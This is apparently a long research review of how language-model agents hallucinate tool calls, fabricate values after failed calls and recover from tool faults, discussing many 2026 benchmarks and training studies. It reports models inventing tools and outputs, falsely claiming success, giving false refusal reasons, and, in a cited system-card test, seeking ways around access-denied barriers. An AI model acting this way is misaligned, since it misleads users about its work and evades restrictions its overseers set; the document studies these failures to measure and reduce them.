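Yin and colleagues argue that the cause is stronger reasoning, not just practice with tools. They trained the same starting model with GRPO on GSM8K maths problems, without tools, and both failure rates rose during training. In one test, a user wanted to change a project's end date, but the only tool available adjusted vehicle routes. The maths-trained model called that tool and entered the project's code as the route name.

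This is good evidence that practice with tool calls isn't the only cause. But training on GSM8K doesn't only change reasoning. Its outcome reward, like CARL's, also favours guessing over answering "I don't know". Ravikumar (2026) argues in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that this incentive explains the result, because the habit of always answering carries over to requests the model can't fulfil.

The same incentive exists in SynTool, where the listed tools can solve every task. It may explain why the search models stopped answering "I don't know" after outcome-reward training. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to abstain, even on unanswerable questions.

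To separate reasoning from reinforcement learning, Yin and colleagues repeated the tool training without a reasoning step before the calls.

| Model | SynTool reward | Failures with no tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.22 | 34.8% |
| Trained without a reasoning step | 0.28 | 41.4% |
| Trained with a reasoning step | 0.45 | 90.2% |

They take the gap between 41.4 and 90.2 percent as evidence that reasoning is responsible. But the model without the reasoning step also learned much less. Its reward rose by 0.06, compared with 0.23 for the model with it.

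In the run with reasoning, the failure rate rose 55.4 percentage points as reward rose 0.23. If failures rise in proportion to reward, a gain of 0.06 would add about 14.5 points, for a failure rate of 49 percent. Unequal learning could then account for about 41 of the 49 points between the two trained models, leaving about 8 for reasoning. This is only a rough estimate, because the true relationship may not be linear. Yin and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, and it would be much more informative to compare the model trained without reasoning to a reasoning checkpoint that had also reached a reward of 0.28.

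Even that comparison wouldn't completely isolate reasoning. A reasoning step may make the model more confident that it should act, but it may also help the model learn the habit that the reward encourages. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing the reward explanation directly by training copies of one checkpoint with different rewards but the same data and training budget, and repeating each run several times. For tool use, one version could include requests whose tool is missing and reward the model for saying so. If the model still reasoned at length but stopped calling missing tools, reasoning alone couldn't be the cause of those calls.

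### Changes inside the model

Yin and colleagues also looked for an explanation by comparing the model's internal activations before and after the GSM8K training. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure that runs from 0 for completely different representations to 1 for identical ones. Similarity stayed above 0.9 on maths questions but fell below 0.75 on tool requests in the early and middle layers. They suggest that training on reasoning disrupts how the model represents requests involving tools.

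The ReCall run doesn't show the same contrast, even though its model failed on every distractor request. After that training, similarity in the first few layers fell to between about 0.86 and 0.88 on both SynTool tasks and maths questions. The contrast may still matter for the maths run, but it doesn't explain tool hallucination in general.

They then trained simple classifiers to tell from the maths-trained model's activations whether a response was correct or hallucinated. The classifiers did best on late layers, where their accuracy was just over 64 percent against a 50 percent baseline. That is too low for a reliable warning system, and it doesn't show that those layers cause the failures.

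### Newer and larger models

Yin and colleagues compared ordinary and reasoning versions of newer models on the same 296 pairs of requests. For Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, they switched a built-in thinking mode on and off. For the other rows, they compared separately released models.

| Model | Failures with no tool, ordinary → reasoning | Failures with an irrelevant tool, ordinary → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
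| Qwen3-4B | 3.4% → 29.4% | 24.0% → 32.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.7% → 6.1% | 23.3% → 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-671B (V3 → R1) | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Kimi-K2 | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

All twelve rates rise, which is unlikely to be chance, but most rise much less than in the ReCall run. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B failed on only four more no-tool requests. Even if every response that changed was a new failure, the one-sided p-value would be 1/16, or 0.06.

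Its larger rise in the distractor test may not be due to thinking mode alone, because the prompts also differed. Reasoning models got a prompt to think first "and then conduct function calling", while the other prompt left out the thinking step. In the no-tool test, where the prompt was the same for both conditions, the two models with a switchable thinking mode changed little between modes.

The separately released models differ in more than reasoning. So do the models in an older comparison in the paper, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed on 34.8 percent of no-tool requests and a model trained on transcripts from DeepSeek-R1 failed on 74.3 percent. DeepSeek built the second model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is specialised in maths, so the two didn't share a starting point. Because of comparisons like this, Yu and colleagues treat a label such as "reasoning model" as a description of a whole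 training recipe. They reviewed 58 sources and found no comparison that established, under matched conditions, that one specific change improved reasoning while reducing factual reliability.

Qwen3's low no-tool rates are also a reason not to apply the 90.2 percent figure to current systems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already failed on a third of these requests before ReCall training, while most of the newer ordinary models failed on about 5 percent or fewer. Training Qwen3 with ReCall might raise its failure rate similarly, or Qwen3 might keep its greater tendency to decline. Nobody seems to have published that experiment.

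Related tests had mixed results. *HalluWorld* (2026), which doesn't test tool use, varied how much two models reasoned before answering. GPT-5.5 hallucinated 4.8 percent of the time both with reasoning off and at its highest setting, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2 to 8.1 percent. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) compared a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one on 309 computer tasks. The reasoning model never invented a tool name, while the other did so 97 times, all in two tasks. The reasoning model also falsely reported success on 21.7 percent of tasks, compared with 33.0 percent for the other. This shows that a reasoning model doesn't always invent more tools than a non-reasoning one, but it doesn't contradict the ReCall experiment, because suitable tools were available on many of these tasks.

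### Prompting and preference training

Yin and colleagues added a sentence forbidding the ReCall model from using any tool that the prompt had not explicitly provided, but this barely helped.

| ReCall model | Failures with no tool | Failures with an irrelevant tool | SynTool reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| Added instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

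They conclude that the behaviour is too ingrained for a prompt to correct. But this was a weak test of prompting, especially with distractors. The prompt explicitly provided the distractor, so the new sentence didn't forbid using it. The sentence also didn't tell the model what to do instead. Telling the model to say when no listed tool can do the job would have been a fairer test.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) worked better. It trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, by minimising

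−log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen reference model, and β controls the strength of the preference. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when π makes y⁺ more likely relative to y⁻ than π_ref does.

In pairs where the needed tool was missing, the preferred response admitted this and the rejected one invented the tool and its output. In pairs where the tool was available, the preferred response called it and the rejected one refused to help. The second kind of pair was meant to stop the model from learning to refuse everything.

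DPO removed 34 of the 55 points that ReCall training had added to the no-tool failure rate. It also removed almost half of the model's 0.23 gain in SynTool reward. Yin and colleagues see this as a trade-off between reliability and capability.

Results from an earlier ReCall checkpoint would help show how good that trade is. If the failure rate rose linearly with reward, a checkpoint with a reward of 0.34 would fail on about 64 percent of no-tool requests, only 8 percentage points more than the DPO model. Stopping training early might therefore have achieved much of the same result. But this was a single attempt at DPO, and a different mix of preference pairs might reduce the reward less.

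*Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* gives some reason to think that a model can hallucinate less about tools without getting worse at its tasks. Its method, Relign, lets the model postpone a call, ask for clarification or choose a different tool. The paper reports fewer tool hallucinations and more reliable task performance on its own benchmark.

Any remedy also needs a check for excessive refusal, since a model could get a perfect score on SimpleToolHalluBench by declining every request. SynTool reward provides that check for the ReCall model, but on different tasks. *AgentAbstain* (2026) uses a paired design and lists 13 other benchmarks, none of which uses one. A paired version of SimpleToolHalluBench would ask for the Blue Elephant's address once with the address tool and once without it, and give credit only if the model handled both correctly.

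### Training with irrelevant tools

Reinforcement learning on tool use can also make a model better at handling missing tools. In *ASTRA*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B with SFT on tool-use transcripts and then with a form of GRPO. During reinforcement learning, they added irrelevant tools to the ones each task needed. They drew the extra tools from three groups based on how similar the tools' descriptions were, so some closely resembled a needed tool and others were plainly unrelated.

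Their reward also discouraged useless calls. If a task has n parts and the model solves s of them with c calls, recall is s/n and precision is s/c (ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). The reward is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to

reward = 2s / (n + c)

A model that solves all four parts of a task in four calls earns 1. If it also makes two useless calls, it earns 0.8. In ReCall, by contrast, the reward depends only on the outcome.

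BFCL shows how each stage affected the model's handling of requests with a missing tool. *RealControlBench* (2026) explains that the model should abstain here until it receives the tool, then call it.

| Model and stage | Ordinary tasks | Missing-tool tasks | Average of all four task types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, before training | 54.0 | 39.5 | 44.5 |
| 14B, after SFT | 67.5 | 25.5 | 48.5 |
| 14B, after reinforcement learning | 67.0 | 56.0 | 58.1 |
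| 32B, before training | 56.0 | 52.5 | 47.9 |
| 32B, after SFT | 67.0 | 40.0 | 52.1 |
| 32B, after reinforcement learning | 76.5 | 65.5 | 64.3 |

SFT raised both models' average scores but lowered their scores on missing-tool tasks. Reinforcement learning then raised the missing-tool scores well above their levels before SFT. The ReCall model's higher BFCL score could hide a similar drop on missing-tool tasks.

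To succeed on these tasks, a model must use the tool once it becomes available, so better tool use could explain part of the rise. But it can't easily explain the change in the 14B model, whose score on ordinary tasks fell by half a point during reinforcement learning while its missing-tool score rose by 30.5 points. The 32B model's gain over its starting model is less certain, because Tian and colleagues also report a score of 47.5 for the same untrained model in another table.

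These results count against the view that reinforcement learning on a reasoning model inevitably makes tool hallucination worse. They also complicate the explanation that tool hallucination comes from rewarding models for always answering, because every ASTRA training task came with the tools it needed and a model that made no calls received no reward. The models may have learned to reject unsuitable tools one at a time and then applied that skill when no tool was suitable.

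Tian and colleagues tested the role of irrelevant tools by training without them, which gave the worst performance. Adding randomly chosen tools from other subjects helped, and choosing them from all three similarity groups helped more. They report this ranking for overall performance, so it doesn't show how much of the gain on missing-tool tasks came from the irrelevant tools and how much from the penalty for useless calls.

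ASTRA also tested whether training preserved reasoning outside tool tasks, using models larger than most of those in the other experiments. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the 14B model averaged 73.5 percent before training and 73.4 after, and the 32B model stayed at 74.9. Averaging 32 attempts per problem removes much of the luck from these scores, but AIME is a small test and covers only mathematics.

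## Tool calls that fail: inventing a value, retrying or saying so

A model can call the right tool correctly and still get nothing it can use. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested what models then tell the user. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash misled the user in 97 of 688 responses (14.1 percent). All 97 came after the tool reported success but returned no usable value, and none came after it reported an error.

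### A benchmark in which every call fails

The benchmark has 1,024 requests for exact values, such as a bank balance, a stock count or a patient's haemoglobin level, from 16 kinds of fictional internal system. The records are invented, so the model can't know the values from training. In CARL's forced-call test, by contrast, a model that received empty or garbled output could often answer from memory.

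Sethi and colleagues call a tool output a failed payload if it contains no valid, usable data for the request. Every tool output in their benchmark is a failed payload. The software forces the model to call the tool on its first turn, allows more calls on the next two turns and then blocks them. Each call returns the same failed payload, so retrying never helps. The only correct response is to say that the tool didn't provide the value.

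Sethi and colleagues count two kinds of response as dishonest. A fabrication presents a value without any warning, and an unfaithful refusal withholds the value but gives a false reason. With F fabrications and U unfaithful refusals in N responses,

dishonest rate = (F + U) / N

Suppose a user asks how many units of product SKU-7GX42 are in stock. The model calls the inventory tool with the right product code. The output has the status "ok", a data field containing null, and a message that the query ran and returned no rows. Null means there is no value, which is different from zero. The warehouse might have plenty of units even though the product is missing from the database.

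| Possible response (invented) | Label | Dishonest? |
|---|---|---|
| The inventory system returned no data for this product. | Honest report | No |
| There may be none in stock, but the system returned no data. | Hedged | No |
| I don't have permission to view stock levels. | Unfaithful refusal | Yes |
| There are 0 units in stock. | Fabrication | Yes |

Reading null as zero is an easy mistake, but a manager who relied on the last answer might order goods the company already has. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a dishonest response to 7 of 86 empty results.

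### How much the error signal explains

The table covers the 688 requests for values that the tool could supply, according to its description. On the other 336 requests, the model could have truthfully refused by citing the tool's limits. The developer's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt) were to base its answer on the value the tool returned.

| Tool output | Status | Dishonest responses, of 86 | Rate |
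|---|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 39 | 45.3% |
| Corrupted value, such as "#Zx!!" | ok | 20 | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | ok | 16 | 18.6% |
| Needed field missing | ok | 12 | 14.0% |
| Empty result | ok | 7 | 8.1% |
| Output cut off before the value | ok | 3 | 3.5% |
| Server error | error | 0 | 0% |
| Timeout | error | 0 | 0% |

The average is 18.8 percent for the six unsignalled failures and zero for the two signalled ones, probably because a model that receives an error status only has to report it. When the status is "ok", the model has to work out from the contents that the call failed, while its instructions tell it to answer from whatever came back.

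By a standard calculation of variance, the signal explains only about a third of the variation between the eight rates, though Sethi and colleagues conclude that it accounts for almost all of it. The signal separates the failures that led to dishonesty from those that didn't, but the rates also differ greatly among the unsignalled failures. It also seems to matter whether something appears in place of the answer. The rates are highest for redacted and corrupted values, which a model can copy straight into a sentence.

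The two signalled failures probably contained nothing that could be mistaken for a value, so the fairest comparison is with the empty and cut-off outputs. Those led to 10 dishonest responses out of 172, against none out of 172 for the signalled failures. That difference is probably real, but it is much smaller than the gap between 18.8 percent and zero. Sending the redacted output again with its status changed to "error" would isolate the effect of the signal. Sethi and colleagues suggest converting silent failures into reported ones before the model sees them, but did not test this.

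The 45.3 percent also covers more than invented values, because repeating the tool's output as the answer counts as fabrication. "The balance is [REDACTED]" therefore counts the same as a made-up balance, though it is useless and would fool almost nobody. Redacted and corrupted outputs produced 59 of the 97 dishonest responses, and the paper doesn't say how many of those only repeated the output. For the other four types of unsignalled failure, the rate was 11 percent.

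Three other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, also fabricated more often when the prompt told them to rely on the tool's output, by 6 to 17 percentage points. Sethi and colleagues trained no models and had no earlier checkpoints to compare these with. Their results show how finished models behave after a failed call, but do not show whether tool-use training caused the behaviour.

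### Giving the model a way to report failure

Sethi and colleagues also examined the prompts that nine widely used agent frameworks give models, and found that none specified what to do when a tool fails. They then tried several additions to their own prompt. The most successful one made the model state, on a line before its answer, whether retrieval was OK or had FAILED.

| Prompt | Dishonest rate |
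|---|---|
| Base the answer on the tool's value | 14.1% |
| The same, plus an instruction to check the output | 6.5% |
| Check the output, with no instruction to rely on it | 4.5% |
| Base the answer on the tool's value, plus the status line | 0.9% |

They attribute the result to naming a state that the model can choose instead of answering. Another possible reason is that the added text also lists what counts as a failure, and the list closely matches the benchmark. It includes errors, empty results, redacted placeholders, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape, but not outdated or cut-off outputs. Those outputs had produced 19 dishonest responses under the original prompt. With the status line, only 6 remained across all eight failure types, so the benefit must have extended beyond the listed failures.

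The ReCall model might also have responded better to a prompt that gave it a way to report a missing tool, although its training rewarded it for making calls.

As with SimpleToolHalluBench, a model could get a perfect score by always reporting failure. Mixing in valid outputs would show whether the status line makes a model reject good data.

### Finding another route

In Sethi and colleagues' benchmark, the model has no way to obtain the value, but in many longer tasks it could use another tool instead. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models find that other tool. Each of its 830 database questions has at least two known solutions that use different functions. When the model tries one solution, the software disables the function the model calls and leaves another solution intact.

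Suppose a question asks which singers are older than the average singer. One function might return their names directly. If that function is unavailable, the model could get the average age from a second function and pass it to a third that lists every singer above a given age. The model has to search a library of 4,450 functions to find any of these.

| Model | Nothing disabled | Function disabled | Share of accuracy kept |
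|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.1% | 35.3% | 55% |

In these failures, the model received a clear error message with the function's name, a notice that it was unavailable and a request to try a different one. A message this clear may be enough for the model to report the failure honestly, but the model still needs to find a second solution.

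The models' main difficulty was finding the right function. In 53 to 66 percent of failed attempts, depending on the model, it never appeared in the search results. When Wang and colleagues skipped the search and put only the three relevant functions in the prompt, disabling one of them hardly affected Qwen2.5-72B. With about 80 functions in the prompt, its accuracy after a failure fell below 40 percent.

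Some of the accuracy may therefore have been lost because the second route is harder, rather than because the model reacted poorly to the error. Removing the first function from the library before the model starts would distinguish between these explanations. If Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored about 41 percent, the failed call itself would not have lowered its accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also gave models questions with only irrelevant functions available, so the right response was to give up. Llama 3.3 often stopped before it ran out of turns, while Qwen2.5-72B usually kept trying. Both have about 70 billion parameters, so size doesn't explain the difference. Across several sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, larger models generally answered more questions correctly but were no better at maintaining their accuracy when a function failed.

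All of these models are now old, and Wang and colleagues described the functions in ordinary prompts instead of using each model's own tool-calling format. The scores probably understate what current systems can do. The experiment also has no before-training comparison, so it can't show whether training on working tools made the models worse at recovering.

### Faults that do not go away

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets AI agents call tools run by outside programs, known as servers. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) bases its test on failures reported in public MCP projects. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 projects, then used the results to set how often each kind of fault occurred in the test.

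In the resulting mix, 71 percent of faults were explicit error messages, 19 percent were wrong or damaged content with no warning, and 10 percent were long delays or calls that never returned. Over 91 percent were permanent, lasting until someone fixed the cause. That share is probably higher than in everyday use, because people rarely report an outage that ends after a few seconds, which is why Iannillo and colleagues call the mix a stress profile.

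One study tested gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on 25 tasks in three agent frameworks. Each combination ran three times under each of three conditions, making 1,350 runs in total. The conditions were no added software, fault-injection software that passed every call through unchanged, and the same software injecting faults. Another language model scored task completion out of 10, and the average fell from 8.08 to 3.23 with faults.

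Much of this fall was unavoidable because, in most runs, the software selected a permanent fault at the first call and applied it to every later call to any tool. Unlike in the database test by Wang and colleagues, the agents often had no working tool to switch to. The score therefore measures both how much the tasks depended on tools and how well the agents coped.

The scoring also penalised some sensible behaviour. In two runs, an agent had no tool output to use and degraded gracefully. In one, it told the user that it couldn't reach the map search and offered to try another approach, and it scored zero on every measure. In the other, it converted units from memory and scored 9.3 for task completion.

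Iannillo and colleagues report that agents "universally treat failures as transient", retrying with small changes instead of assessing whether the fault will last. In one case, an agent valuing cars noted that all three tools had denied access, that permissions might be the problem and that it could stop, but it kept trying until it ran out of turns. In another, an agent spent four rounds of planning on the theory that its parameters were in the wrong format.

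These case studies come from a single model and framework, and the paper's broader counts don't support the word "universally". After a failure, agents in two of the three frameworks more often stopped calling tools than retried, and agents in the third usually switched to a different tool. The analysis flagged 38 runs for repeated retries, averaging about four in a row. Agents do retry needlessly, but this experiment doesn't suggest that they usually do.

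### Larger models under faults

Iannillo and colleagues found no sign that the larger model was more robust.

| | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Runs completed, no faults | 99.1% | 96.9% |
| Runs completed, with faults | 95.6% | 91.1% |
| Score with faults, completed runs | 3.26 | 3.68 |
| Score with faults, unfinished runs counted as zero | 3.12 | 3.35 |

The last row combines the two rows above it. The larger model finished fewer runs but gave better answers when it finished, which left it slightly ahead overall. Nearly all of its unfinished runs hit the time limit, and a larger model takes longer to run on the same hardware.

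The paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", is stronger than this evidence supports. The larger model kept almost the same share of its fault-free score as the smaller one, but the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 39 percentage points worse to 37 points better, so the larger model could be much more or much less fault-tolerant. Both models also come from one family, and the comparison includes no published checkpoint of either from before its tool training, so it can't show how that training affected their handling of faults.

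### Training on examples of recovery

In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training, although they used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. They took tool-use transcripts from ToolBench, a public collection, and inserted failures. GPT-5 then rewrote each transcript from the point of failure to show a suitable recovery, which produced more than 50,000 examples.

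Training minimises

L = L_SFT + λ · L_rec

where L_SFT is the usual imitation loss and L_rec is the same loss counted only on the text after a "Recovery:" label. The second term gives extra weight to the corrective steps, and λ sets how much.

How the model should recover depends on the kind of error. After a server error, it should retry, waiting longer each time, then stop and report the failure after three or four attempts. If the user lacks permission, it should report this without retrying. If a resource doesn't exist, it should check the address and then try another tool. An agent that followed these rules would not have kept calling the three car-valuation tools that had denied it access.

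When a call fails during the test, PALADIN also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and supplies the matching recovery. Google's Gemma-3-12B recovered from 23.75 percent of failures before training and from 89.68 percent after training, with the look-up (the abstract gives 89.86). Without the look-up, it recovered from 61.4 percent.

| Recovery rate | Before training | Trained on successful transcripts only | PALADIN training, no look-up | PALADIN training and look-up | CRITIC baseline |
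|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 32.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 37.7% | 33.5% | 73.3% | 94.7% | 81.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 51.4% | 81.2% | 96.1% | 89.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 49.2% | 48.6% | 79.8% | 63.4% |

CRITIC corrects the model during the test instead of training it to recover. In Vuddanti and colleagues' version, a second model checks each call for errors and can often choose from a list of ready-made recoveries. This version worked better for all four models than PALADIN's training without the look-up. Much of the headline gain therefore comes from giving the model the right recovery when it needs it, which requires no learning.

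The second column of scores gives more direct evidence on whether ordinary tool training does harm. After being trained to imitate only successful tool use, models recovered more often in three cases and slightly less often in the fourth. They also became less likely to claim success after a failure.

| False claims of success, as a share of failures | Before training | Successful transcripts only | PALADIN training, no look-up | PALADIN training and look-up |
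|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 71% | 32% | 35% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 43% | 32% | 31% | 5% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 40% | 19% | 27% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 35% | 43% | 19% |

Without the look-up, training on recoveries prevented false claims no better than training on successes alone, and it did worse for three of the models. So at least in this test, imitation training with only working tools did not teach models to pretend that a broken tool had worked. Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward might still teach them to pretend, because it can reward a lucky guess made after a failure.

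### Do PALADIN's test failures resemble its training failures?

The training and the main test overlap in several ways. The test pairs requests from ToolBench, the source of the training transcripts, with failures drawn partly from the same set that Vuddanti and colleagues had built. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries used in training, simulated the tools during the test and graded the responses, using guidelines that listed the expected recovery for each failure. A model could therefore score well by learning GPT-5's preferred responses to the errors it simulates, and a different but equally good recovery might not count.

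Vuddanti and colleagues also built a test from unused requests and errors that were not among the stored failures. They report that PALADIN kept 95.2 percent of its recovery performance on unseen tools. But the recovery rates they give in the text for unseen errors, such as 79.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 94.7 percent for Qwen2.5-14B, are identical to those from the main test. Two different sets of failures would be very unlikely to produce the same scores for every model, so these numbers are poor evidence of generalisation.

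A third test used requests from another group's benchmark, ToolReflect. Gemma-3-12B recovered from 86.1 percent of failures, up from 22.8 percent before training. This is better evidence that the method works on new requests, although the same simulator ran the tools and GPT-5 again graded the results. Running PALADIN on the faults that Iannillo and colleagues collected would be a harder and more independent test, because those faults came from real projects.

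### A broken search tool in OpenAI's safety tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety, includes a test of this behaviour in much more capable models. In the Broken Search Tool test, the model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but search is unavailable. The model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this.

At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI later ran a slightly updated version of the test on two cheaper models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed nearly three times as often as GPT-6 Luna. These ratios show a clear improvement, but they don't show how often any of the models failed, since a tenfold drop could be from 50 percent to 5 or from 1 percent to 0.1.

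The test also measures only part of graceful degradation. A model that answered correctly from memory but didn't mention the broken search would fail, while one that mentioned it and then made up an answer would pass. Scoring the answer as well as the admission would expose both errors.

OpenAI ran the test without the standard developer prompt that its products use to discourage deception, so the older models may have been more honest in use. The comparison shows that newer models can be both better at using tools and more honest about broken ones. Because it compares generations of models, it doesn't show what tool training contributed.

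### When another route is the wrong response

The same card describes a test of whether a model respects barriers it meets during office work, such as an access-denied error or a content restriction. OpenAI counts looking for a way around the barrier as a failure. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 64 percent of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in 19 percent.

In the database test by Wang and colleagues, a model that tried another function after an error was following the instruction in the error message. Training that rewards only finished tasks could encourage the same persistence whether the error comes from an outage or a restriction. To respond well, the model has to tell the two apart, but the error message may not make the difference clear. "Access denied" could mean that a password has expired or that someone has deliberately blocked the agent. PALADIN's rule for permission errors is to stop and report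 the problem, which works in either case.

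## Tool output that looks right but is wrong

A tool call can succeed and return a complete, sensible value that is wrong. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, describe an agent that has to find the store with the highest revenue. The answer is Store B, with $450,000, but the tool attaches that amount to Store A. Because the amount is right, the agent can't catch the error by checking whether it is plausible and has to look at the source table again. On 118 tasks with altered output of this general kind, a GPT model succeeded 26 to 39 percentage points less often than with correct output, depending on the agent framework. Working tools can mislead in similar ways. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, points out that a partial result, unlike an error, remains available for later reasoning.

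### Why junk is the easier test

A model can tell that an off-topic passage is useless by comparing it with the question. That comparison won't catch a stale or altered value, because the value still fits the question.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They gave 14 models factual questions and a web search tool, then rewrote the search results to contain one of three kinds of wrong answer. The examples are for a question about the chancellor of Germany.

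| Wrong answer in the search results | Example | Share of answers that repeated it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor | 68.0% |
| Invented name or implausible number | Teslan Fengrave | 36.9% |
| Answer to a different question | 11 | 12.6% |

Models repeated the plausible answers more than five times as often as the unrelated ones. CARL's small losses with irrelevant and garbled text are therefore weak evidence of how it would handle plausible but wrong tool output.

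The 68.0 percent includes questions the models couldn't answer alone, where they had little reason to doubt the search results. On questions that a model got right in at least two of three attempts without tools, a plausible wrong result still replaced the right answer 56.4 percent of the time. For four more capable commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, the figure was 33 to 40 percent on a smaller set of questions.

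Models don't always catch wrong tool output, even when they could check it. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) reports that models often quietly correct output they can recompute and almost completely trust output they can't. But when Yang, Song and colleagues altered the output of a code tool on arithmetic problems, OpenAI's models repeated the wrong number on about half or more of the problems they could solve alone. Six models repeated 40.2 percent of the wrong numbers that came from the tool but only 1.8 percent of those the user supplied.

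### Errors with and without a message

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested whether agents notice a wrong value in the middle of a longer task. The 24 tasks came from BFCL and took place in simulated systems, such as a file system or a travel-booking service. Kraishan's software injected one fault per run, and later calls worked normally. The fault was one of four:

- The call timed out.
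- The tool became unavailable.
- The tool rejected the call because a parameter's name had changed.
- The call succeeded but returned a wrong value of the right type, such as a number off by 20 to 60 percent or a list with an item missing.

The first three produced an error message. A separate model read each tool result and what the agent wrote next, without knowing whether there had been a fault, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its judgment matched a human's on 86 percent of 92 runs.

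| Tool result | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% |
| Wrong value, no error message | 58.8% |
| Timeout | 91.6% |
| Tool unavailable | 91.2% |
| Parameter renamed | 91.2% |

The first row shows that agents often reported a problem when the call had succeeded, so some of the 58.8 percent may be false alarms. Suppose agents really notice a share d of the wrong values and raise false alarms at the usual rate on the rest. Then

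d + (1 − d) × 0.268 = 0.588

which gives d ≈ 0.44. On that assumption, agents missed more than half of the wrong values. The same correction lowers the rate for faults with an error message only from 91 to 88 percent.

Kraishan measured recovery by comparing the final state of the simulated system with its state after a separate fault-free run by the same model. Models vary from run to run, so even two fault-free runs matched only 63.3 percent of the time. Runs in which a tool returned a wrong value matched 60.4 percent of the time. Only an unavailable tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9 percent.

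Wrong values can still be harmful. If an agent reads a wrong share price and reports it to the user, this measure counts the run as a recovery because every file and booking is as it should be.

Kraishan compared a reasoning model with an ordinary one from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families and found no clear difference in recovery. The reasoning models treated faults as problems 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Some may have noticed more than they wrote in their replies. Yang, Song and colleagues read the full reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where the models went on to repeat a wrong number from the code tool. One model had mentioned a conflict in 88 percent of those runs and the other in 96 percent. Across all 14 models, only 4.2 percent of the answers that repeated a wrong value from search or code warned the user.

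Kraishan also told the two Claude models to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what they expected. This had no clear effect on the share of wrong values they treated as a problem, which went from 60.6 to 59.6 percent. Yang, Song and colleagues had some success with a more specific instruction, which told models to investigate conflicts by making further tool calls. With it, models repeated 30.4 percent of the wrong numbers from the code tool, down from 40.2 percent, and 70.0 percent of those from search, down from 75.4 percent. Accuracy when the tools were right almost didn't change.

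Another tool call helps only if it returns better information. Tao and Yin found that retrying the task worked well when they altered only the first tool output. When they altered later outputs too, agents sometimes checked a wrong answer and still adopted it.

### Search results that replace what a model knew

Ordinary, unaltered search results can also lead a model to replace right answers with wrong ones. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 198 GPQA science questions. Its score fell from 44.9 percent without tools to 39.9 percent with them, a net loss of about ten questions. One such drop could be chance, but scores also fell with tools when the model's reasoning mode was on, and in both modes of the 32-billion-parameter version. The same tools raised Qwen3-8B's scores on two benchmarks that depend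 more on looking things up.

Żywot and colleagues attribute the GPQA loss to search results overriding correct knowledge, and they describe two examples. In one, the model knew the correct value of an identifier, but search returned a different value, and a code tool used that value to calculate a wrong answer. In the other, the searches found nothing useful, and the model gave up on a question it could answer from memory. These examples were selected, so they don't show how common either failure is.

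In the tests with invented bank balances and stock counts, the only correct response to a failed call was to report that the tool had returned nothing. In the second case, the same honest report kept the model from giving a right answer. A model that knows the answer should give it and say that the search didn't confirm it.

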